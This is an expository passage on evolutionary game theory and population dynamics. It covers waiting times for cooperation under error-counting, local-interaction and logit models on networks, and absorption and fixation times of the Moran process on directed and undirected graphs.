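Weidenholzer also reviews two objections to predictions based on counting errors. Bergin and Lipman pointed out that players may err more often in some states than in others. If the 101 players err with probability ε when they cooperate but only ε² when they defect, the probability of leaving all-defect is of order ε^80, against ε^60 for leaving all-cooperate, so defection is stochastically stable. Kim and Wong showed that adding a useless move can also reverse the prediction. Suppose a third move always gives the worst payoff to the player who makes it, but lowers the payoff of a cooperator who meets it far more than that of a defector. A single player who makes this move by mistake can then make defection everyone's best reply.

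The prediction also depends on players making best replies. Weidenholzer describes work by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which players meet at random and imitate whoever did best, and the payoff-dominant state is selected instead. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (2022) notes similar results for some imitation rules on random networks.

### The wait for ten players and for fifty

Now suppose that everyone revises in every period, with ε = 0.05, and that cooperation becomes everyone's best reply once 40% of the population cooperate. If everyone starts by defecting, the only cooperators in each period before that threshold is reached are the players who err, and the number of errors has a binomial distribution. The expected wait to reach the threshold is 1 divided by the chance that at least 0.4N players err in the same period. For ten players this chance is about 0.00103, so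 the wait is about 970 periods.

| Players | Errors needed | Expected wait in periods | Crude estimate, (1/ε)^(0.4N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 970 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 8 | 350,000 | 2.6 · 10^10 |
| 50 | 20 | 10^13 | 10^26 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.6 · 10^25 | 10^52 |

The crude estimate is 1 divided by the chance that 0.4N particular players err. It is too high by a factor of 165 for ten players and about 10^13 for fifty, because errors by any 0.4N players are enough. There are 210 ways to choose four players out of ten, and 4.7 · 10^13 ways to choose 20 out of 50.

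Error counting still gives the correct winning state as ε tends to 0, because N stays fixed and the number of choices is then a constant. But this constant nearly doubles with each additional player, so the true wait grows like e^(0.556N), or 1.74^N, while the crude estimate grows like 3.31^N. The crude exponent is within 10% of the true one only if ε is less than about one in 110 million.

With ten players, the population takes about 12 million periods to return from cooperation to defection. The long-run prediction is useful for a group of this size because the group starts to cooperate after about a thousand periods and then continues for millions. With fifty players, moving from defection to cooperation takes about 10^13 periods and returning takes about 2 · 10^27, so in practice the population stays wherever it starts. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's example, which Weidenholzer retells, is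 the QWERTY keyboard. It is widely thought to be inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently are very unlikely to replace it.

### Small clusters on a ring

Ellison (1993, *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*) concluded that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone meets everyone, but showed that this can change when players meet only their neighbours. Suppose players sit on a ring and reply to the two players beside them. With a threshold of 40%, one cooperating neighbour is enough to make cooperation the best reply.

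If two adjacent players cooperate by mistake in the same period, each has a cooperating neighbour, so both keep cooperating. The defectors on either side also have a cooperating neighbour and start to cooperate. Without further mistakes, the cluster of cooperators grows by two players per period. A pair of defectors among cooperators does not spread, because each defector still has a cooperating neighbour and switches back.

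For 50 players and ε = 0.05, two adjacent players err together after at most about nine periods on average, and the cluster they form then takes about 24 more periods to cover the ring. When everyone meets everyone, the same population takes 10^13 periods. On a longer ring, clusters start in many places at once, and each has to cover only its own stretch. Ignoring errors within the clusters, about 98% of players are in a cluster after 40 periods, whatever the length of the ring.

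Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, describe how the 1993 proof makes this precise. In the worst case, nobody outside a small neighbourhood ever cooperates, but there is still a fixed time after which everyone inside very probably cooperates. In the real process, cooperators outside can only speed this up. This argument would not work for Pavlov players, because an extra cooperator can delay full cooperation among them.

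In a survey of evolutionary models, Sandholm argued that only those with local interaction give credible predictions that do not depend on history.

### The radius–coradius theorem

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, turned error counting into a test that also bounds the wait. Let A be an absorbing state of the process without errors, or a set of such states. Its basin of attraction consists of the states from which the process without errors is certain to reach A. The theorem uses two numbers:

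- The radius of A is the smallest number of errors that can take the population from A out of its basin.
- The coradius of A is the number of errors needed to reach its basin from the state where this is hardest.

If the radius is greater than the coradius, A contains all the stochastically stable states. The expected time to reach A is then at most of order (1/ε)^coradius as ε tends to 0. For the 101 players who all meet one another, all-cooperate has radius 60 and coradius 40.

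On a ring where each player replies to the k nearest players on either side, k adjacent cooperators are enough for cooperation to spread. The players just outside the cluster have k cooperators among their 2k neighbours, which is above the threshold. The coradius of all-cooperate is therefore at most k. The process can leave the basin of all-cooperate only if errors break up every group of k + 1 adjacent cooperators, which takes at least about N/(k + 1) errors. If N is greater than (k + 1)², cooperation wins in the long run, and the wait is of order (1/ε)^k. With k = 1 and 50 players, the coradius is 1 and the radius is at least 25.

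Weidenholzer points out that the objection about unequal errors also fails when there is a large gap of this kind. If errors by defectors have probability ε² instead of ε, reaching cooperation counts as up to 2k errors instead of k, but leaving cooperation still takes a number of errors that grows with N.

The coradius can greatly overstate the wait if the population can settle in other absorbing states on the way. Ellison therefore defined a modified coradius, which subtracts the radius of each absorbing state that the path passes through. Suppose players sit on a 20-by-20 square grid that wraps around at the edges, and each replies to four neighbours. With a threshold of 40%, a player cooperates if at least two neighbours do. Two diagonally adjacent errors can produce a two-by-two block of cooperators, which then stays as it is. One error next to the block gives the player beside the error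 a second cooperating neighbour, so cooperation can spread along that side and turn the block into a larger rectangle. Covering the grid this way takes roughly twenty errors, but they need not happen together. Each rectangle has radius 1, so subtracting the radii cancels every error after the first two, and the modified coradius is 2. With ε = 0.01, the modified coradius gives a wait of order 10^4, while the coradius gives one of order 10^40.

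These orders leave out factors that depend on N, as the crude estimate for the well-mixed population did, so the theorem alone does not prove that the wait on a ring stays bounded as N grows with ε fixed. Proving this requires an argument like the one in the 1993 paper.

### Barriers on other networks

In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, Montanari and Saberi (2008) asked which networks in general allow fast convergence. Their players follow the logit rule, under which an error is less likely the more it lowers the player's payoff. The odds of making a move increase exponentially with β times its payoff advantage, and errors disappear as β tends to infinity.

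If the players switch to cooperation one by one, we can calculate a value after each switch by counting the edges between cooperators and defectors and subtracting 1 − 2x* for every neighbour of every cooperator. With a threshold x* of 40%, we subtract 0.2 per neighbour. The highest value is the barrier for that order of switching, and the population will most probably follow an order with the lowest barrier.

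On a ring with two neighbours each, the first cooperator creates two mixed edges and the value is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Each further cooperator next to the last leaves two mixed edges and subtracts another 0.4, so the barrier is 1.6 for every N. On the complete graph, k cooperators give approximately k(N − k) − 0.2kN, which peaks at k = 0.4N with a value of 0.16N². (One factor of N is there because players add up payoffs from N − 1 neighbours.)

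Montanari and Saberi prove that the time to reach all-cooperate from the worst starting state is e^(2βΓ), apart from factors that matter less as β grows. Here Γ is the barrier of the hardest part of the network, and neighbours outside that part count as cooperators. They find the following:

| Network | Barrier as N grows |
|---|---|
| Links only between nearby players on a line, grid or similar | bounded |
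| Grid plus random links, long ones rare | at least of order log N / log log N |
| Grid plus random links, long ones common | of order N |
| Random regular network | of order N |

The last three rows require that the advantage of cooperation is not too large. For a random regular network in which each node has k neighbours, the total subtracted per cooperator must be below k − 2. With a threshold of 40%, this holds for every k ≥ 3.

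The number of neighbours therefore does not determine the speed. With four neighbours per player, cooperation spreads quickly on a square grid but slowly on a random regular network. On the grid, a cooperating cluster has relatively few edges to defectors, and once it is large enough, it can grow with few further mistakes. On a random network, almost any group has many edges to outsiders, so there is no small cluster from which cooperation can spread. For Pavlov players, by contrast, the square grid appeared to be slow.

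### Errors that stay common

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that cooperation can spread quickly on every regular network, including the random ones. Their players also use the logit rule, but the errors have a fixed probability instead of disappearing, and the target is a majority of cooperators. A period contains N revisions by randomly chosen players, so each player revises once per period on average.

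The wait depends heavily on the form of the errors, even when everyone meets everyone. Under the logit rule with ε = 0.05 in all-defect, a player in the 40% game cooperates with probability 0.05 if nobody else does, but with probability 0.19 if 20% do, because the error then reduces the player's payoff by less. When between about 10% and 25% of players cooperate, the number of cooperators still tends to fall, but only slightly. The wait therefore grows like e^(0.011N), and the exponential factor is below 2 for 50 players. When errors always have probability 0.05, the wait grows like e^(0.556N).

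The downward drift disappears when the advantage for cooperation is somewhat larger. Kreindler and Young measure this advantage by α = (R − T)/(P − S) − 1, which is 0.5 in the 40% game. The threshold is 1/(2 + α). At ε = 0.05, a population in which everyone meets everyone has no barrier once α exceeds about 0.74. For regular networks, Kreindler and Young prove that α above 0.83 is enough when the initial error rate is at least 5%.

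Their argument can be restated using a straight line L that lies on or below f, where f(x) is the probability that a player cooperates when a fraction x of its neighbours do. On a regular network, the average fraction of cooperating neighbours equals the overall share of cooperators. Because L is straight, its average over all players is its value at that share, however the cooperators are arranged. If L(x) is above x for every x up to 1/2, cooperation grows on average whenever cooperators are in the minority.

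For α = 1.5 and ε = 0.05, the best line is approximately L(x) = 0.030 + 0.970x. It exceeds x by at least 0.014 for x up to one half, so Kreindler and Young's formula gives an upper bound of about 29 periods on the expected wait for a majority, for any number of players and neighbours.

*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) extended this to all networks, including those whose links go one way or change over time. It

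counts every player equally, whereas Kreindler and Young's result for irregular networks weighted players by their number of neighbours. Under that weighting, the hub of a star counts as half the population, so it can make up the required majority alone.

The proof also replaces f by L, which makes the process slower but turns it into a simple form of copying. In the example, a revising player tosses a biased coin about 3% of the time and copies a random neighbour the rest of the time. The coin gives cooperation with probability 98%. We can therefore trace any player's current move back through a chain of copying, which usually ends at a coin toss once enough time has passed. The more general bound is weaker, at about 420 periods for this example.

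Both bounds need a suitable line. The proof by Arieli and colleagues requires f(x) to be above the line x · f(1) for every x between 0 and 1. The 40% game doesn't meet this condition at ε = 0.05, since at x = 0.15 a player cooperates with probability 0.137 and the line is at 0.148. When the condition fails, the expected wait can grow without limit on some families of networks, even if the target is a small share of cooperators.

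### Why the answers differ

Montanari and Saberi's theorem and Kreindler and Young's both apply to a random network with four neighbours per player and α = 1.5. The first implies that the wait until everyone cooperates has an exponent proportional to N as the error rate approaches zero, whereas the second implies that the expected wait until a majority cooperates is at most about 29 periods when the initial error rate is 5%.

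Much of the difference comes from the noise. With a fixed error rate, a larger population makes more errors in every period, and under the logit rule each error makes further errors more likely. If errors are rare enough, this feedback no longer overcomes the pull towards defection. When everyone meets everyone and α = 1.5, the barrier returns once the initial error rate falls below about 3.3%, and the wait is then exponential in N. Kreindler and Young's 5% is not far above the rate at which the conclusion changes, at least for these networks.

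The target also matters, because with fixed noise all-cooperate is exponentially hard to reach however quickly cooperation spreads. If each player errs with probability 0.05, a population of 1,000 in which everyone means to cooperate will have no defectors in only about one period in 2 · 10^22. The target therefore has to allow for some defectors. Rare holdouts also matter less if the target is a majority of cooperators. In Montanari and Saberi's second type of network, small, tightly connected groups create the barrier, and they delay cooperation only at the very end.

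Fixed noise seems more sensible for predicting behaviour in a large population, since people do not make fewer mistakes just because there are more of them. Vanishing noise is better for finding which state prevails in the long run, and for comparing networks when errors are rare.

### Reaching a set quickly and leaving it slowly

Ellison and colleagues keep the noise fixed and call convergence to a set fast only if the process reaches the set quickly and leaves it slowly. It reaches the set quickly if the expected time to get there stays bounded as N grows, and leaves slowly if the probability of getting any fixed distance away within any fixed time tends to 0.

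They give a criterion for each, based on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state, as the potential function does for the Pavlov ring.

1. Suppose V is never negative and falls by at least c/N on average at each revision outside the set. Then the expected time to reach the set is at most V at the start divided by c, in periods.
2. Suppose V is lower in the set than outside it and falls at this rate just outside the set, V changes smoothly enough, and each revision can move the process by at most a constant divided by N. Then the process leaves the set slowly, and the time to get a fixed distance away grows exponentially with N.

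The proof of the second criterion repeats the negative drift argument, using an exponential of N · V that decreases on average. The same kind of barrier makes cooperation hard to reach in one game and hard to lose in another.

When everyone meets everyone, V can be the share of defectors. This does not work on a ring where each player has two neighbours. If cooperators and defectors alternate, every player's best reply is to switch, so the share of cooperators does not change on average. The number of players whose best reply is cooperation increases in that state, but it does not change on average when every third player cooperates, while the share of cooperators rises. Ellison and colleagues add the two quantities, giving the share of cooperators a weight of 3ε, and show that the sum increases on average until cooperation is the best reply for most players.

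If cooperation is risk dominant, the expected time until cooperation is the best reply for at least a fraction 1 − 4ε of players is at most 2/ε² periods on every ring of more than two players. With ε = 0.05, that is at most 800 periods to reach 80% of players. The estimate from growing clusters was far lower, but it ignored some errors and assumed that everyone revises at once.

The criteria also cover networks for which the older proofs fail. In one example, each player on a ring responds to its two neighbours and two players drawn at random from the whole population. With a threshold of 40%, a player needs two cooperators among these four to cooperate. Without errors, small clusters of cooperators tend to shrink from the edges, so the argument for the ordinary ring does not apply. But Ellison and colleagues prove that if ε is above 0.065, play converges quickly to states in which more than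 a fraction 1 − 1.5ε of players cooperate.

Limited information can remove the barrier even when everyone can meet everyone. Suppose players in the 40% game respond to just two randomly chosen others, so one cooperator among the two is enough to make them cooperate. If a fraction x cooperates, a revising player sees at least one cooperator with probability 2x − x², which is greater than x for every x between 0 and 1. Occasional errors in observing others get cooperation started, and it then grows by itself. Ellison and colleagues prove fast convergence to more than 75% cooperation for any such error rate between 0 and 1/2.

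### How people play

These results assume that players reply to what others did last, with errors of a known form. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play the stag hunt on a highly clustered network and on a random one. The clustered network did not reach the efficient outcome more often than the random one, contrary to what earlier simulations had suggested. The participants did not simply make best replies. When Antonioni and colleagues simulated the rule that participants followed, the results agreed with the experiment.

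The speed also depends on what players can see. In an experiment reported in *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* (2024), some participants could see the choices of people who were socially close but not directly connected to them. Adoption of the innovation reached about 60% in roughly a fifth of the steps otherwise needed, and 80% in less than a tenth.

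## A fitter type spreading over one-way links

Absorption can take exponential time even without a game. Suppose mutants always have fitness r > 1 and all other individuals, called residents, have fitness 1. The population follows the Moran process, except that individuals occupy the nodes of a network and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Links can be one-way, so that A's offspring can replace B but not the reverse. If every node can be reached from every other by following links, the population is certain to end up all mutant or all resident.

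*Approximating Fixation Probabilities in the Generalized Moran Process* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) proves that the expected absorption time is at most of order n^4 if all links go both ways. *Absorption Time of the Moran Process* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) constructs networks with one-way links on which the expected absorption time is exponential in n.

### The potential on two-way networks

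The number of mutants is a poor measure of progress because it can fall on average even though mutants are fitter. In a star with a mutant hub, 99 resident leaves and r = 2, a leaf becomes a mutant whenever the hub reproduces, but any leaf that reproduces replaces the hub with a resident. The number of mutants is therefore about 50 times as likely to fall as to rise.

Díaz and colleagues instead use a potential function in which each mutant counts for 1 divided by its number of neighbours (its degree). Consider a link between a mutant with *a* neighbours and a resident with *b* neighbours, in a population with total fitness *W*.

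- The mutant replaces the resident with probability (r/W) · (1/a), which raises the potential by 1/b.
- The resident replaces the mutant with probability (1/W) · (1/b), which lowers the potential by 1/a.

The link therefore changes the potential by an average of (r − 1)/(W · a · b), which is always positive. In the star, losing the hub lowers the potential by only 1/99, while gaining a leaf raises it by 1, so the gains more than offset the frequent losses.

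Until absorption, at least one link joins a mutant to a resident. Since a and b are below n and W is at most rn, the potential rises by more than (1 − 1/r)/n³ per step on average. It never exceeds n, so the expected absorption time is at most

r/(r − 1) · n^4.

For 100 individuals and r = 2, this is 200 million steps. If the mutants die out, the proof adds a new mutant at random and continues, which can only lengthen the time.

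If r is below 1, the potential falls on average, and the bound is of order n³ for a single random mutant. If r = 1, the potential has no drift, but it still fluctuates enough to give a bound of order n⁶.

### Double stars

The n^4 bound assumes that the drift is as weak as possible at every step. *Phase Transitions of the Moran Process and Algorithmic Consequences* (Goldberg, Lapinskas and Richerby, 2018) showed that the absorption time grows more slowly than n^(3+ε) for every positive ε. This bound is nearly the best possible, because double stars need at least order n³ steps.

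A double star consists of two equal stars whose hubs are linked. Suppose mutants have taken over one star and residents hold the other. For the mutants to spread, their hub must reproduce and its offspring must replace the other hub, which is one of its n/2 neighbours. This takes order n² steps on average. The new mutant hub then has almost n/2 resident leaves as neighbours. Its chance of reproducing before one of them replaces it is only of order 1/n, so it takes order n³ steps to get a mutant onto a leaf of the second star.

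Goldberg and colleagues call a group of nodes a barrier if the potential rises by much less than 1/n² per step when mutants hold exactly those nodes. They prove that mutants that reach a barrier almost always take over. Any later barrier they reach contains the earlier one, which limits the total delay.

### Regular networks with one-way links

One-way links do not always make absorption slow. In a regular directed network, every node has d incoming and d outgoing links. Mutants have as many links to residents as residents have to mutants, because each total is d times the number of mutants, minus the links among mutants. The number of mutants therefore rises r times as often as it falls, wherever the mutants are.

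The number of mutants follows a random walk biased upward, and it takes each value at most 1 + 1/r times on average. Between changes, individuals replace others of their own type. The average wait for a change is at most rnd/(r + 1) steps, even if only one link leads from mutants to residents and one leads back. Multiplying the visits by this wait and summing over all numbers of mutants gives an average total of at most n²d steps.

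For a fixed d, absorption therefore takes at most order n² steps, and Díaz and colleagues also prove that it takes at least order n log n. It takes order n² on the ring, whether the links go one way or both, and order n log n on the complete graph and on nearly all random regular networks with two-way links. So good connections speed up the spread of a fitter type, whereas they delay cooperation among Pavlov players.

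### A loop that holds the mutants

The exponential family consists of three parts joined in a loop:

- **The clique** has N individuals, all linked to one another in both directions. Each also has a one-way link to the bottom of the climb.
- **The climb** is a chain of N individuals. Each has a single outgoing link, to the next one up.
- **The return path** is a long one-way chain from the top of the climb back to the clique. Its last member has a link to everyone in the clique. Each of the others has a link to the next member and a link to someone in the climb.

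The links from the return path to the climb are spread evenly, so each member of the climb receives 4⌈r⌉ of them, where ⌈r⌉ is r rounded up to a whole number. For r = 2 and N = 20, the clique and the climb have 20 members each and the return path has 161.

Suppose mutants fill the clique and everyone else is a resident. Mutants often enter the climb, where the foremost one advances with probability r/W. But 4⌈r⌉ residents on the return path have links to its position. Each reproduces with probability 1/W and uses that link half the time, so the foremost mutant is lost with probability at least 2r/W, which is twice the probability that it advances.

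An attempt that starts at the bottom therefore reaches the top with probability at most 1/(2^N − 1), as in the walk with the unfavourable coin. With r = 2 and N = 20, attempts begin at most about once in 110 steps, so mutants need more than 100 million steps on average to reach the top. They cannot enter the return path and replace the residents who have been pushing them back until they get there.

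The process can also end if residents retake the clique. The last member of the return path keeps sending residents in, but they face fitter mutants there. A random-walk estimate gives a time that grows roughly like r^N, so for r up to 2 this is the easier way for the process to end. Díaz and colleagues state a lower bound on the absorption time proportional to 2^N. Their estimate for the clique supports only a base smaller than 2, but the time is still exponential.

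The exponential time is a mean, and many runs end early because the first mutant's type soon dies out. For r = 2, the first mutant appears in the clique about one time in ten, and its type takes over the clique in about half of those cases. So at least about one run in twenty gets stuck for an exponentially long time, which is enough to make the mean exponential.

The loop could not hold the mutants if its links went both ways. Mutants in the climb could then replace the residents that replace them, and each two-way link between a mutant and a resident would raise the potential on average. A one-way link from a resident to a mutant can only lower the potential.

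The long delay occurs well before the end of a takeover. *Fixation location in structured populations* (Brewster, Lippner and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average time during which only one resident is left, in runs that end in fixation. This time is longest when the resident's node rarely receives offspring. But every node has an incoming link from a node with at most n − 1 outgoing links, so the average is at most n(n − 1) steps.

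### Larger and smaller advantages

The loop has to be built for a particular r, because fitter mutants need more links into the climb to hold them back. On any given network, a large enough advantage makes absorption fast. *Fixation times on directed graphs* (Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec, 2023) proves that absorption takes at most 2n³ steps if r is at least n².

Suppose there are k mutants. At least one of them has a link to a resident, and when it reproduces, it replaces a resident with probability at least 1/k. At worst, each of the n − k residents replaces a mutant whenever it reproduces. The number of mutants is therefore at least r/(k(n − k)) times as likely to rise as to fall. Since k(n − k) is at most n²/4, this ratio is at least 4, so the number drifts strongly upward.

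A fitness advantage of n² is unrealistic, but a much smaller one can be enough to keep absorption times polynomial. In simulations of a network with four columns of nodes, Brewster and colleagues found that the absorption time grew exponentially for r = 1.1 but polynomially for r = 100.

Kopfová and Tkadlec (2024), in *Colonization times in Moran process on graphs*, study the limit in which residents never reproduce. They prove that takeover then needs at most n³/2 − n²/2 steps on any network, and they identify the network that needs exactly this many. Its nodes stand in a row, with a link from each node to the next and to all earlier ones. If the first i nodes are mutants, only node i can add another. It gets its turn once in n steps on average and picks the next node one time in i, so this takes n · i steps. Adding up from i = 1 to n − 1 gives the bound. (These steps include turns in which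 the process picks a resident and nothing happens.)

At the other extreme, no type has any advantage. *Maintaining diversity in structured populations* (Brewster, Svoboda and colleagues, 2025) considers populations that start with n different types and analyses the time until one is left. The slowest networks it describes, called contracting stars, have several arms joined at a centre. Neighbours on an arm are linked both ways, and each individual also has one-way links to all those further in on the same arm. Offspring can jump inwards but move outwards only one place at a time, so types near the ends of different arms are very hard to displace. With two arms, the expected time until one type is left is 2 to a power of order n log n, which eventually exceeds c^n for every constant c. No directed network can be slower, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

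The orders of growth in the three settings are:

| Network | Residents never reproduce | Fixed r above 1 | No fitness differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | n log n | n log n | n² |
| Ring | n² | n² | n³ |
| Star | n² log n | n² log n | n³ |
| Double star | n² log n | n³ | n^4 |
| Slowest known directed network | n³ | exponential | 2^(order n log n) |

On a particular network, however, a slightly larger advantage can increase the fixation time, the average length of a successful takeover. On a star with four nodes and a mutant that starts on a leaf, the fixation time rises until r is about 1.023 and then falls. With a small advantage, the mutant type takes over in some runs that would otherwise have ended in its extinction, and those runs tend to be long. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026) prove in *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*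 that on every two-way network, the fixation time from a given node keeps decreasing as r grows, once r is large enough.

### Comparing two populations in continuous time

Proofs about these networks often replace the process with a simpler one that favors the mutants. This requires showing that adding mutants never hinders their spread, which is less obvious than it sounds.

On a line of three nodes, 1–2–3, with r = 2, a single mutant at node 2 reproduces with probability 2/4 and picks node 1 half the time, so node 1 becomes a mutant with probability 0.25. If node 3 is also a mutant, the total fitness is 5 instead of 4, so node 2 reproduces less often and the probability drops to 0.2. Therefore, no step-by-step coupling of two populations can guarantee that the one that starts with more mutants always has mutants everywhere the other does.

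Díaz and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each individual its own clock and having it reproduce when the clock rings. The waits between rings are exponentially distributed, with a rate equal to the individual's fitness. A new mutant therefore adds reproductions without slowing anyone else down, and the order of reproductions still follows the original process.

The coupling runs two copies of the population together, with every mutant in copy A also a mutant in copy B. The copies share their clocks, and an individual that is a mutant only in B gets an extra clock there, with rate r − 1. When a shared clock rings, the same individual reproduces onto the same neighbour in both copies. When an extra clock rings, a mutant reproduces in B only. In either case, every mutant in A is still a mutant in B.

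Adding mutants at the start therefore never lowers the fixation probability, and a similar coupling shows that increasing r never lowers it either. Earlier work had assumed the first result without proof. The Pavlov process has no such monotonicity property.

Díaz and colleagues use the coupling to show that some regular networks with two-way links need order n² steps for any fixed d above 2. They attach a small group of individuals to each node of a ring and compare the process with one in which mutants on the ring are never lost. Even then, the mutants move around the ring at a limited speed, so getting most of the way around takes time proportional to n, during which about n² reproductions occur.

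### Estimating fixation probabilities by simulation

The simplest way to estimate a fixation probability is to run the process many times and count the takeovers. This is efficient if takeovers are not too rare and runs are not too long. On a two-way network with r above 1, a randomly placed mutant's type takes over with probability at least 1/n, and the n^4 bound limits the length of a run.

Díaz and colleagues used these two facts to build an algorithm. To estimate the takeover probability within a relative error ε, with probability at least 3/4, it uses about 1.4n²/ε² runs. For 100 individuals and an error of 10%, that is 1.4 million runs. It takes at most on the order of n^8/ε^4 steps in total, which is polynomial but far too many in practice. Goldberg and colleagues' algorithm simulates only the steps that change the population, and stops a run once takeover is nearly certain. If no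 node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the number of steps it needs does not depend on n.

If r is below 1, takeovers can be exponentially rare, so counting them no longer works even though the runs are short. With one-way links and r above 1, the fixation probability is still at least 1/n, but a single run may take exponentially long. Stopping all runs after a set time can bias the result, because the completed runs then include too many quick extinctions. Kopfová and Tkadlec note that no efficient algorithm is known even for approximating the fixation time on networks with one-way links.

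Many such networks can still be simulated safely. The 2023 paper by Brewster and colleagues bounds the fixation time by n^6/f^4, where f is the chance that a single newcomer with no fitness advantage takes over from the starting node where that chance is smallest. Solving n linear equations gives f, so a researcher can calculate the bound before running a simulation. In the loop, f is exponentially small because a newcomer at the bottom of the climb has to reach the top.

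For a large class that the paper calls balanced networks, f is at least 1/n², so the fixation time is at most n^14. This class includes all two-way networks, all regular ones and several directed networks that biologists have studied because they favour fitter mutants. The paper also calculates the fixation times for all 5,048 networks of five nodes in which every node can reach every other. The slowest was a star with two-way links, so slow directed networks may be uncommon, at least among small networks.

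### Other update rules and games

The order of birth and death can also vary. Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies first and its neighbours compete to replace it. The n^4 bound for two-way networks also holds under this rule, and *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves it for an even mixture of the two rules. For other mixtures, the paper proves it only for some kinds of network, including suitable random ones when r is above 1.

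No such bound can hold for all games, because in the snowdrift game the absorption time is exponential even on the complete graph, where all links go both ways. The potential argument requires mutants to be fitter than residents in every state, but in the snowdrift game each type is fitter only when it is rare. Díaz and colleagues note that most work on absorption times with game payoffs covers only complete graphs, stars and rings.

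More recent work on games seems to be mainly approximations and numerical results. *The Impact of Time Delay on Mutant Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2024) examines games in which payoffs affect fitness only after a delay. As the delay increases, the fixation time rises, then falls and levels off. With a very long delay, fitness stays at the values it had when there was a single mutant, so the process becomes a Moran process with constant fitness.
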